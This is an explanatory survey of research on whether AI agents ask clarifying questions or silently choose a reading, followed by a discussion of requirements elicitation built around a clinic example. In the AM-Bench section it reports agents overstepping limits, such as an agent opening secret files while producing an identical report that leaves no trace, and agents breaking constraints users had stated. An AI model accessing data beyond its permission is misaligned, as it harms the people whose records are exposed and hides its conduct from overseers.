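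An answer can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supplying the missing information at fixed points during 84 of the altered tasks. On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through passed 78% of the time. The pass rate fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70%, about the same as when they never learned it. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly, probably because agents could find some of it by exploring. The groups were small, and on the office tasks the timing of goal information made no clear difference.

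Mistakes also do more harm when other work depends on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents that receive one request after another, found that agents failed the next request far more often when they were building on a wrong assumption. Once the mistake was repaired, the work was as reliable as if it had never been wrong.

Agents differ in how much each question helps them. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking. GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet 0.17, so GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions for the same improvement.

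Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet would ask less if questions seemed a bigger burden on the user. They told it that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, was working on other tasks but available, or was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. In this test they measured average progress through each task, which was 39.3% without questions.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in progress (points) | Gain per question |
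|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Sonnet asked more questions when the answer mattered more and when asking would burden the user less. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing information was critical to the outcome and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the missing information was benign and the user was a busy executive.

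An agent with a high gain per question may still have asked the wrong number of questions, because the measure leaves out how much time each question takes and each failure wastes. The agent with a waiting user asked 142 more questions than the executive's agent and gained 8.9 more points. At the clinic's invented figure of 3 minutes per question, the extra questions would take about 7 hours. If a failed attempt wastes an hour and partial progress saves a proportionate share of it, the extra questions would save about 27 hours. Under those assumptions, the executive would have been better off with more interruptions.

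## Whether AI systems ask, or silently pick one reading

The agents in Pu and colleagues' tests asked questions because their instructions included a warning that critical information might be missing. People rarely add such a warning, since they don't know what they have left out. Without it, most AI systems ask much less. They can often tell that a request is unclear if someone asks them whether it is, but when they are given only the request, they usually start work. How often they stop to ask depends on what is missing, how their instructions are worded and which harness runs the model.

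### Recognizing that a question is ambiguous

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models the same 1,000 factual questions in two tests. The questions came from AmbigQA, a collection in which people have marked the questions that have several reasonable readings. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In the first test, the models only had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In the second, they had to answer it, and another model recorded whether they asked anything back.

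| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the models recognized most of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5% of them. They also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two kinds. GPT-4.1 was one of the better models at telling them apart, but if it had asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about half of the clear ones. To ask well, these models would need to get better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones, as well as ask more often.

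Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages made answers more accurate, but Claude Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. GPT-4o recognized 62.4% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. An agent that searches a clinic's files before acting could make the same mistake, since it will nearly always find some definition of a missed appointment.

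These models date from 2025 or earlier. (The paper mostly labels the Claude models version 3.5, but one appendix table lists version 4.5.) The models also had little reason to ask, because their instructions were to answer and misreading a trivia question wastes only a few seconds. An answer that began "In the 1982 film" would have counted as a direct answer, so the results don't show whether a model picked a reading silently or stated its assumption.

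### What changes when the instructions mention asking

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents ask when a mistake would be more serious. They took 500 reports of problems in public software projects and had a language model shorten each one into a vague summary. Agents then had to fix each problem from either the full report or the summary.

When the instructions didn't mention asking, the agents almost never did. The researchers then tried three wordings. In the neutral one, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear; in a firmer one, to check that it had all the necessary information; and in the strongest, that asking was critical to success. The table compares the neutral and strongest wordings. A good agent would have low figures in every column.

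| Model | Did not ask about a summary: neutral | Did not ask about a summary: strongest | Asked about a full report: neutral | Asked about a full report: strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

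Only Claude Sonnet 4 became better at both. With the strongest wording, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked about far more of the summaries but also about a third of the full reports, and Llama asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when told that asking was critical. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of these wordings, although it averaged about six questions per report when a different prompt made asking compulsory.

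These models are now old. The researchers also counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would have counted as silent.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, ran a similar comparison on newer models. Their 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, each require several searches in sequence and contain one to three deliberate ambiguities. For example, a description might fit several people, or a question might ask for the "best" without giving a measure. The agent received either a neutral prompt, which didn't mention that the question might be ambiguous, or a guided prompt, which did and told it to ask when necessary.

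The warning helped agents notice ambiguity more than it helped them finish the task. On average across ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity, which falls with both missed ambiguities and needless questions, rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. Correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 1.05 questions per task, up from 0.58, but its final answers became slightly less accurate.

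The test also showed that a model that rarely asks questions can still ask good ones. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about 15 questions in the whole test, but 94.7% of them were on target by the researchers' measure. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, and 78.6% of its questions were on target.

Tao and colleagues compared what agents did when they reached an ambiguous step. Agents that searched and then asked the simulated user got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed early and 51.9% for those that kept searching before they guessed. The researchers think that repeated searching often means an agent has already found several candidates but has not asked the user to clarify.

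The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of asking, because the simulated user always had a clue that would settle the ambiguity, and agents may have searched longest on the hardest steps. But the pattern held for all nine models compared, and an agent can't learn by searching more which of two people the user had in mind.

The agents detected false statements more easily than descriptions that fit several things. A false statement conflicts with the search results, whereas each reading of an ambiguous description seems plausible on its own. The builders in Madge and colleagues' game had the same difficulty with ambiguous phrases.

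### Which gaps lead to a question

In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues tested how agents respond to each kind of gap. They prepared a complete version of each of 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory or writing a report from a website's logs. They also made six incomplete versions of each task, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

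Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run counted as unfinished if the agent asked one and waited for a reply. Success in the table means the agent finished the task and kept to its constraints, including those that the incomplete version did not mention.

| What was unclear | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated gain in success if someone had replied (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
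| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

An unclear goal lowered completion by an average of 57.2 points across the ambiguous and missing versions. Unclear constraints lowered completion by an average of only 2.1 points, but they lowered compliance by 73.0 points.

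Agents asked most often when the gap stopped them from working. An agent has a reason to stop if it doesn't know what to produce, but it can finish a task without knowing about a restriction. Still, most agents with a missing goal did not ask. About two thirds of the runs that failed for lack of a goal contained no question, so waiting for a reply explains only part of the fall in completion.

When the context was unclear, agents did more work instead of asking. They used about 62% more tokens, the units of text a model processes, than with complete instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources, much as in the long searches Tao and colleagues observed.

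An agent can break a constraint without leaving any sign of it in the finished work. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to write a report from access logs. It was run in two of the harnesses, with constraints that were either complete or ambiguous. In some of the ambiguous runs, it opened a file of secret material that it should have left alone, but all twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical. It didn't ask a question in any run. Similarly, an agent at the clinic could read patients' mental health records while counting missed appointments and still hand in the right count.

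How much to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule is debatable. When the constraints were missing, none of 2,880 runs succeeded, which suggests that the tasks led agents strongly toward the forbidden sources. The researchers had deliberately included tools that gave access to protected information. The 73-point drop therefore shows how badly agents can do when a rule is left unstated in a difficult setting, and they may do better in ordinary work. The low rate of asking is still worrying, because some files look sensitive even when nobody has mentioned a rule, and a human analyst would probably check before opening mental health records.

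To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This estimate is generous because it assumes that one reply would supply everything missing. The estimated gain was 24.1 points when the goal was missing and 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. The gain for missing constraints was small mainly because agents rarely asked. In the few runs where they did, the estimated success rate was 64.8%.

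Huang and colleagues advise users to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the context. Following this advice, a clinic manager with time to add only one sentence to the request would use it to say which records the agent may open. The agent might ask what "missed appointments" means, but it is much less likely to ask about the records.

### The same model in different harnesses

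How often a model asked a question depended heavily on its harness. This table gives the share of runs in which the model asked one, averaged over the six incomplete versions, and, in brackets, the estimated gain in success from a reply.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.6% (8.3) | 9.5% (7.2) | 33.0% (20.6) | 8.7% (6.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.9% (4.2) | 13.4% (10.7) | 47.3% (27.2) | 3.0% (0.4) |
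| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% (5.2) | 4.6% (2.5) | 10.0% (7.9) | 5.6% (3.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% (10.4) | 9.6% (7.3) | 10.5% (8.5) | 19.4% (11.9) |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% (9.1) | 10.4% (6.1) | 32.1% (16.7) | 5.9% (2.8) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in nearly half of its runs in NullClaw and in 3% of its runs in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more in OpenClaw than in NullClaw. Most of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw. The average rates of the other three are within about two points of each other, and among them the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness.

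How often an AI system asks questions therefore depends on both the model and its harness. A model reported to ask good questions may hardly ask any in a different product.

A test that leaves questions unanswered favors agents that guess, so the combination that looks best also depends on whether anyone replies. With no replies, GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate on the incomplete tasks, at 30.6%. If the estimated gains are right, replies would raise that rate to 36.7%, but they would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro in NullClaw from 26.2% to 53.4%.

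A model's success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of either result. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest average success on complete tasks and the lowest on incomplete ones. All five models are from 2026, but the test did not include the newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Research agents that assume

An agent that doesn't ask can still say what it has assumed. Wen and colleagues counted how often research agents did this. They took queries from three existing collections and removed details such as the time period, the technical terms and the criteria for a good answer. Then they gave the shortened queries to three agents that search for sources and write long reports, without telling them that anything might be missing.

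The researchers grouped the results by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or answered without any sign of having noticed a gap, which they called "unaware". These are the shares for each group when they had removed every kind of detail.

| Agent | Collection | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
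| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
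| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked noticeably more than the other two, smaller models trained specifically for research. When the researchers removed only one kind of detail, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of its runs on any collection.

The label "unaware" may be too strong. The researchers judged awareness from the agent's recorded reasoning and its answer, so "unaware" means that neither mentioned a gap. Su and Cardie's results suggest that some of these agents would have called the query ambiguous if asked.

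On ResearchQA, the reports' scores for covering what the original query asked for fell by 60% to 65%, but the accuracy of citations in the other two collections did not change significantly. One query asked about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with the inhaled drug tranexamic acid. Without the mention of tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could not tell from checking that report's sources that it answered a different question.

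Answers still lost quality when the agent stated an assumption, and in three of four comparisons they lost more than when the agent seemed unaware of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap does more damage whatever the agent does. They also scored only the first report, so nobody could correct the assumption. Any benefit to a real user would come later, if reading "I have assumed you mean bleeding from the lungs" prompted them to correct the agent.

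### What happens in real sessions

In controlled tests, researchers know what information is missing because they removed it. They don't have that advantage with records of real work, but they can see how often agents ask questions of the people they work for.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to the caption of a chart covering 500,000 sessions, reproduced by MarketNews, Claude Code asks for clarification more often as tasks become more complex. People also interrupt it more, but the agent's own stops increase faster. The software vendor Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

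Many of these stops had little to do with an unclear request. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped, which were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). If the same mix applied to the most complex goals, Claude Code would have stopped to clarify a vague request in about 2% of turns. A choice between approaches can also settle what the user wants, but the choice may only be about how to write the code.

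Fewer human interventions need not mean worse work. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which carries Anthropic's text, reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic is describing its own product, and its staff know that product unusually well.

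Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found much less asking in almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, whether the developer wrote all, some or almost none of the final code. Developers interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

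Asking a question could not have prevented all of this pushback. When a developer reports that the program crashes, for example, the AI may have understood the request perfectly. Most of the sessions also went well in the end. A language model rated their success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for failures that a developer visibly corrected or complained about, and found 16,118. In 26.95% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. The researchers linked 44.10% of these misreadings to an instruction that left out something important. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls.

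Multiplying the two figures gives about 12% of all breakdowns that a well-chosen question might have prevented. In the most common type of breakdown, at 38.33%, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had already stated. A question would seldom help there, and sometimes asking was the violation, because the developer had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation.

The 12% is a rough figure. When two people labeled the causes of 100 breakdowns, they agreed on 65%, and the model that labeled the full set matched their final answers 72% of the time. The method also misses any misreading that the developer fixed without comment or never noticed. It is especially likely to miss silent commitments, since the agent said nothing to draw attention to them.

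### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the rates differ because the researchers counted different things. Huang and colleagues counted runs, all of which had a gap, and found a question in about 14% of them. Baumann and colleagues counted turns, and many turns have nothing to clarify. A small rate per turn also becomes a larger rate per session. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code session has five messages from the developer. If an agent asks in 3% of turns, and each turn is independent of the others, it will ask at least once in about 14% of five-turn sessions. The match with *AM-Bench* is a coincidence, but 3% per turn and 14% per session can describe the same behavior.

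The difference between the two studies of Claude Code is harder to explain, and Baumann and colleagues found it surprising. Complexity accounts for some of it, because the 16.4% applies only to the most complex goals, while the 3% covers every kind of request, including many to explain existing code. But Darwin AI reports that Claude Code asks a little over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. That would put the rate on simple tasks at up to 8%, which could still be well above 3%. The rest of the difference may come from the users, since the developers in SWE-chat had chosen to publish their sessions, or from how each study defined asking.

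An agent can also ask more on hard tasks and still make more silent choices on them, because hard tasks contain more gaps. If an agent asks about one gap in ten, it asks at least one question on 10% of tasks with one gap and 57% of tasks with eight. But on a task with eight gaps, it still settles about seven of them without asking or telling the user.

The low rates of asking may do little harm when turns are short. The median Claude Code turn in SWE-chat lasts about 20 seconds, so a developer can often correct a wrong guess as quickly as answer a question, much like the architects in the building game. Much of the pushback may give the AI information that it would otherwise have to ask for.

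But one SWE-chat turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more, and a research agent delivers its whole report at once. And people can correct only the mistakes they see. A developer who wanted separate pages will notice endless scrolling, but can't tell from the finished page which files the agent opened to build it.

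## Drawing out what people have not said

A clarifying question helps only if the worker knows what to ask about and the person can answer. The clinic's receptionist might have a routine for empty slots that the manager has never noticed and the receptionist would never think to mention. Software developers use the term "requirements elicitation" for learning what the people concerned need from a system, including what they do not mention unprompted.

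Many software projects have trouble drawing out what people have not said. Méndez Fernández (2016) reports on a survey of 228 companies in ten countries, in which one person from each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. "Incomplete and/or hidden requirements" came first. It was chosen by 109 respondents (48%), and 43 called it a major cause of project failure. Flawed communication between the project team and the customer came second, chosen by 93, and 45 blamed it for failures.

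In *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements*, Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016) looked more closely at the answers from Austria and Brazil. Of the 80 people there who rated hidden requirements, 57 agreed at least partly that their own projects had this problem. Most respondents worked on the supplier's side, and customers might have named a different problem. Respondents could also report only the hidden requirements that eventually came to light.

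### Why people leave things out

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, use shoelaces to explain why asking people how they do something is often not enough. Nearly everyone can tie a bow, but people describe it very badly because they learned by watching and have never had to put it into words. Sailors may do better, since they have names for knots and their parts. Social scientists call this the say-do problem. People's accounts of how they weave a basket or write a program often differ from what an observer sees them do. Goguen and Linde advise, "Don't ask people to describe activities that they do not normally describe." They add that anyone who does ask should not believe the answers.

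Other tacit requirements are easy to put into words but seem too obvious or unimportant to mention. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) describes an art historian who wanted software to help identify who had painted a picture. The historian knew that many of the photographs the software would need existed only on paper, but didn't mention this until the analyst asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff.

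People may also know the answer but prefer to keep it to themselves. A receptionist who thinks the doctors cause half the delays is unlikely to say so in front of them.

Sometimes there is no answer to draw out yet. Goguen and Linde argue that clients do not start with a complete idea of the system. The client knows the organization, the developers know what the technology can do, and the requirements come from combining the two in conversation. Belkin and colleagues similarly suggest that there may be no complete need behind a request.

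The right method depends on why something has not been said. A well-chosen question was enough for the paper photographs, but a skill that nobody can describe has to be observed in use. The receptionist may need a private conversation, and a manager who has not decided may need something to react to.

### How a skilled analyst works

An analyst begins by listing the people the system will affect, because whoever commissions the work rarely sees all of it. At the clinic, these include the receptionist, the doctors, the person who draws up the rota and the patients. The patients who miss appointments are the hardest to interview.

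The analyst then prepares by reading the booking log, learning the clinic's vocabulary and drafting a script of questions. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, used earlier research to draw up rules for such scripts. The rules include starting with questions that need no context, asking one thing at a time and avoiding technical jargon. Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, in *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, note that knowing the field helps an analyst ask better questions, but may also convince the analyst that they know the answers better than the customer does.

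The interview should open with broad questions. After the introductions, the analyst asks how things work now and what goes wrong, and leaves the new system until later. A broad question can still be clear. A receptionist knows how to answer "What happens when a patient can't come?" but would have to guess what the analyst wants to hear if asked "What are your expectations?"

The answers should lead to follow-up questions. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) explain in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* that these can clear up an ambiguity, check a statement or pursue an unexpected topic, but the interviewer has to think of them while still listening. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, 22 interviewers who had taken an hour's class asked an average of 1.15 follow-up questions per topic, while untrained interviewers with help from an AI system asked 3.43.

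A skilled analyst also asks for concrete cases. "How do you handle cancellations?" tends to bring out the official procedure, while "What happened with the last one?" is more likely to bring out the exceptions. Bano and colleagues cite a study by Shuraida and Barki, who found that analysts who encouraged concrete examples were more likely to produce satisfactory requirements. Stories can also contain knowledge nobody has written down. Goguen and Linde mention photocopier repairers who taught novices by telling "war stories" about problems the manuals did not cover.

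But a story is still told after the event, and Easterbrook (2004) warns interviewers to watch for rationalizations. So the analyst should also observe the work. In an hour at the reception desk, the analyst will see how often the phone rings while a patient waits to check in, which the receptionist may have stopped noticing.

After that, a sketch or prototype gives people something to react to, but it has to be realistic enough for them to imagine using it. Goguen and Linde describe workers who wanted a space to work together and agreed to a design that added a protruding section to a long table. When they used it, the angle made it harder than before to look at documents together.

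Finally, the analyst summarizes what they have understood, so that the other person can correct it while both are still in the room.

The order is flexible. In an approach they call "zooming", Goguen and Linde would start with the watching, so that the analyst learns how people divide up their own work before writing questions about it. Interviews or questionnaires would then show which problems matter most, and the analyst would study recorded conversations in detail only for those, because that work is slow. For a job as small as the clinic's, an hour of watching at the desk before the first interview would probably be enough.

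### Last Tuesday's missed appointments

Suppose the analyst asks the manager and the receptionist, "What are your requirements for the new system?" The manager says that it should send a text two days before each appointment, be easy to use and comply with the privacy rules. The last point is useful, because the analyst could not have learned it from the booking log. But the analyst still doesn't know why the slots are empty.

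The analyst then asks, "Can you take me through the appointments people missed last Tuesday?" The receptionist opens the booking screen, which shows six. At the second one, the receptionist says, "That one was fine."

The screen shows that the patient missed the appointment, so the analyst asks what "fine" means. The patient had left a voicemail on Monday afternoon. The receptionist had given the slot to someone on a paper list of people who wanted to come in sooner, a list the manager has never heard of.

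"Could you have done that with any of the others?" the analyst asks. Two more patients had left messages on Monday evening. But on Tuesday the phone started ringing at eight, and the receptionist did not get to the voicemail until ten, after both slots had passed. The other three patients gave no warning.

This shows that cancellations have to reach the desk in time to fill the slot, and without adding to the phone calls, which nobody had listed as a requirement. A reminder that ends "Please call us if you can't come" might make things worse. The analyst has also learned that the log counts an appointment as missed even when another patient took the slot, so it overstates how long the doctors are idle.

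The analyst sums up: "So you need to hear by the evening before." "No," says the receptionist, "an hour is plenty. Half the people on my list live around the corner." A system designed around the analyst's summary would have left slots empty that the clinic could have filled.

One Tuesday may not be typical, so the analyst should check a few weeks of voicemails before concluding that a third of missed appointments are cancellations heard late.

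### How ambiguity exposes tacit knowledge

The analyst found out about the paper list because a remark did not make sense. Ferrari and colleagues studied moments like this in 34 interviews. One analyst talked to 11 experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy, and to 7 software engineers, about software they wanted. The researchers examined 232 remarks that the analyst had found ambiguous.

In the researchers' account, an analyst interprets a remark, then checks whether that interpretation fits what they already believe about the goals, the other requirements, the setting and how the system might work. The researchers saw this process go wrong in several ways.

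| What went wrong | What the customer said | What the customer meant |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst could not give the remark a meaning | An art historian used the "connoisseurship method" | Judging who painted a picture from the style and themes of the artist's earlier work |
| The meaning did not fit what the analyst believed | A bus passenger wanted to know the time until the bus came, and also where it was | The passenger wanted to switch to other transport if traffic was holding up the bus |
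| More than one meaning fitted | A dashboard should show what is happening in "specific areas" | Geographical areas, where the analyst had thought of topics too |
| The analyst settled on the wrong meaning | A mother wanted a baby swing whose movement could "change" | Its direction, where the analyst had understood its frequency |

The last kind is the most dangerous, because an analyst who notices nothing has no reason to ask. The analyst discovered the misunderstanding about the swing only when the mother later described sequences of movements in different directions. Without that remark, the analyst would have unknowingly committed to a wrong interpretation.

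In the first three cases, asking about the odd remark revealed more than the meaning of a word. Ferrari and colleagues call information tacit when it matters to the project and the customer has it but mentions only something connected with it. The bus passenger had asked for a location without saying why they wanted it. An analyst who picked a plausible reading without asking would have lost the clue to what was left unsaid.

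Ambiguous remarks revealed different things depending on the customer. In interviews with the experts, 61% of these remarks led to tacit knowledge about their field, and only 4% led to nothing new. In interviews with the software engineers, 59% led to tacit requirements, and only 9% led to nothing new.

The researchers warn that these figures are only informative. They judged their own interviews and could count only ambiguities that somebody eventually noticed. The high percentages therefore don't show how much tacit knowledge the interviews missed.

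An ambiguity can also reveal that the customer has not thought something through. A physician wanted software to help general practitioners diagnose skin conditions, and said the aim was to prevent unnecessary visits to dermatologists. The physician then complained about wrong prescriptions, a different problem. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then restated the main aim as helping general practitioners recognize when a condition might be severe.

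Pursuing confusing remarks can't help if nobody makes one. In an interview about a smart elevator, neither side thought of safety certification, so neither made a remark that would have led to it. Someone would have had to ask another expert or read the regulations to find the omission.

### Interviews, observation, prototypes and workshops

Each technique suits some kinds of hidden need better than others.

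| Technique | What it reveals well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Goals, opinions, reasons and past events | Skills people can't describe, and differences between what they say and do |
| Observation | Routines, interruptions, workarounds and skills | Rare events, private reasons and how people would use a system that does not exist yet |
| Prototype | Reactions to a possible solution, and needs people recognize only when they see it | Needs that have nothing to do with the solution shown |
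| Workshop | Disagreements between departments, and what people can settle together | Skills people can't describe, and views that junior staff won't express in front of senior staff |

Goguen and Linde make the strongest case for observation, because it does not rely on people's explanations of their own work. But observation takes a lot of labor, especially if a skilled person has to transcribe video. Their case also rests mainly on argument and examples from other fields, and they acknowledged that software projects had hardly tried the detailed methods they favored.

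Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed existing experiments in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Sorting cards, ranking items and asking people to think aloud tended to work less well. None of these three involves watching people at their ordinary work, so the result does not contradict the case for observation. Goguen and Linde also distrusted thinking aloud, because people shape what they say for the listener.

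More surprisingly, the analyst's experience did not seem to matter, and intermediate representations, such as diagrams that an analyst draws on the way to a specification, had no significant benefit. The companies that Méndez Fernández surveyed, by contrast, most often blamed hidden requirements on inexperience and weak qualifications. The finding about diagrams is a reason to be cautious about sketches, though a diagram that helps an analyst organize information serves a different purpose from a prototype that a receptionist can try.

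Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary, because researchers had not repeated most of the underlying studies. Their review is also twenty years old. It is reasonable evidence for starting with an interview, but weak evidence against adding another method.

Hickey and Davis write in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that less experienced analysts often choose a technique because it is the only one they know or because it worked last time. An analyst who only interviews people will keep missing the needs they can't describe, and nothing in the interviews will show that those needs were missed.

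### Mistakes that beginners make

Bano and colleagues studied 28 groups of master's students. Each group had 15 minutes to interview a customer, played by an experienced researcher, about a new system. The students had attended lectures, and their teachers had given them videos of good and bad interviews and told them about common mistakes. Reviewers still found 34 different kinds of mistake. These are five of the most common.

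| Mistake | Groups (of 28) | How it shows in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Asking vague questions | 21 | The customer asks what the question means, or answers a different one |
| Ending without a summary | 19 | The conversation stops after the last answer, and nobody checks what the group understood |
| Not building rapport | 16 | There are no introductions, and the first line is a direct question |
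| Opening badly and asking in the wrong order | 15 | Questions about success criteria come before any about what the customer wants |
| Not identifying other people to consult | 12 | Nobody asks who else the system affects or whom to talk to next |

Other mistakes are easy to spot in a transcript. Some students asked the business owner technical questions that the owner could not answer, such as "If the system fails do you have a backup?" Some asked the same question twice, a sign that they had not listened. If a group asked no follow-up questions, its transcript would be a list of unrelated questions and answers.

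The short time limit may explain some of the missing summaries, and an analyst with an hour might do better. Practice did not help much, though. In a second study, the researchers followed nine groups of new students through three interviews and gave them feedback along the way. The groups kept making mistakes in how they worded questions, what they left out and the order in which they asked, but the later interviews may have been harder because they called for more specific questions.

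It is less clear how much these mistakes matter. The researchers chose the nine groups to include the best, average and worst marks for the final specification, and found no clear link between those marks and the quality of the interviews. With so few groups, they could easily have missed a link. In the first study, groups that worded their questions badly or left out important ones tended to write poor minutes. One group asked the customer, "what do you think is the better performance", and recorded that the owner hoped customers could track their requests online, which would not tell a developer how fast the system had to be.

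## Whether AI systems ask useful questions

A question is useful if the answer could change the result, the person asked can give it, nobody has given it already, and the worker then uses it. At the clinic, asking which font the text reminders should use wouldn't change the result, because the patient's phone decides that. If asked how many patients would cancel if cancelling were easier, the manager couldn't say. "Do you want fewer missed appointments?" repeats the request. And an analyst who learns that the desk needs only an hour's warning, then builds a system that needs a day's, hasn't used the answer.

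Some studies have raters judge whether a question looks good, others count the needs that the questions bring out, and a few check the finished work. Few studies do all three. AI systems do much better at asking questions that look good to raters than at bringing out needs.

### AI interviewers compared with people

In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o interviewed students who played the customer, which was either a hair and nail salon or a ski company with three resorts. In some of the 33 interviews, the model was given a three-sentence instruction, and in the others a long one that included published advice on interviewing.

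Raters then looked for the kinds of mistakes that Bano and colleagues had catalogued. GPT-4o made about as many as human interviewers had in 18 earlier interviews. Those interviewers were students who had been taught about these mistakes, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with an experienced analyst.

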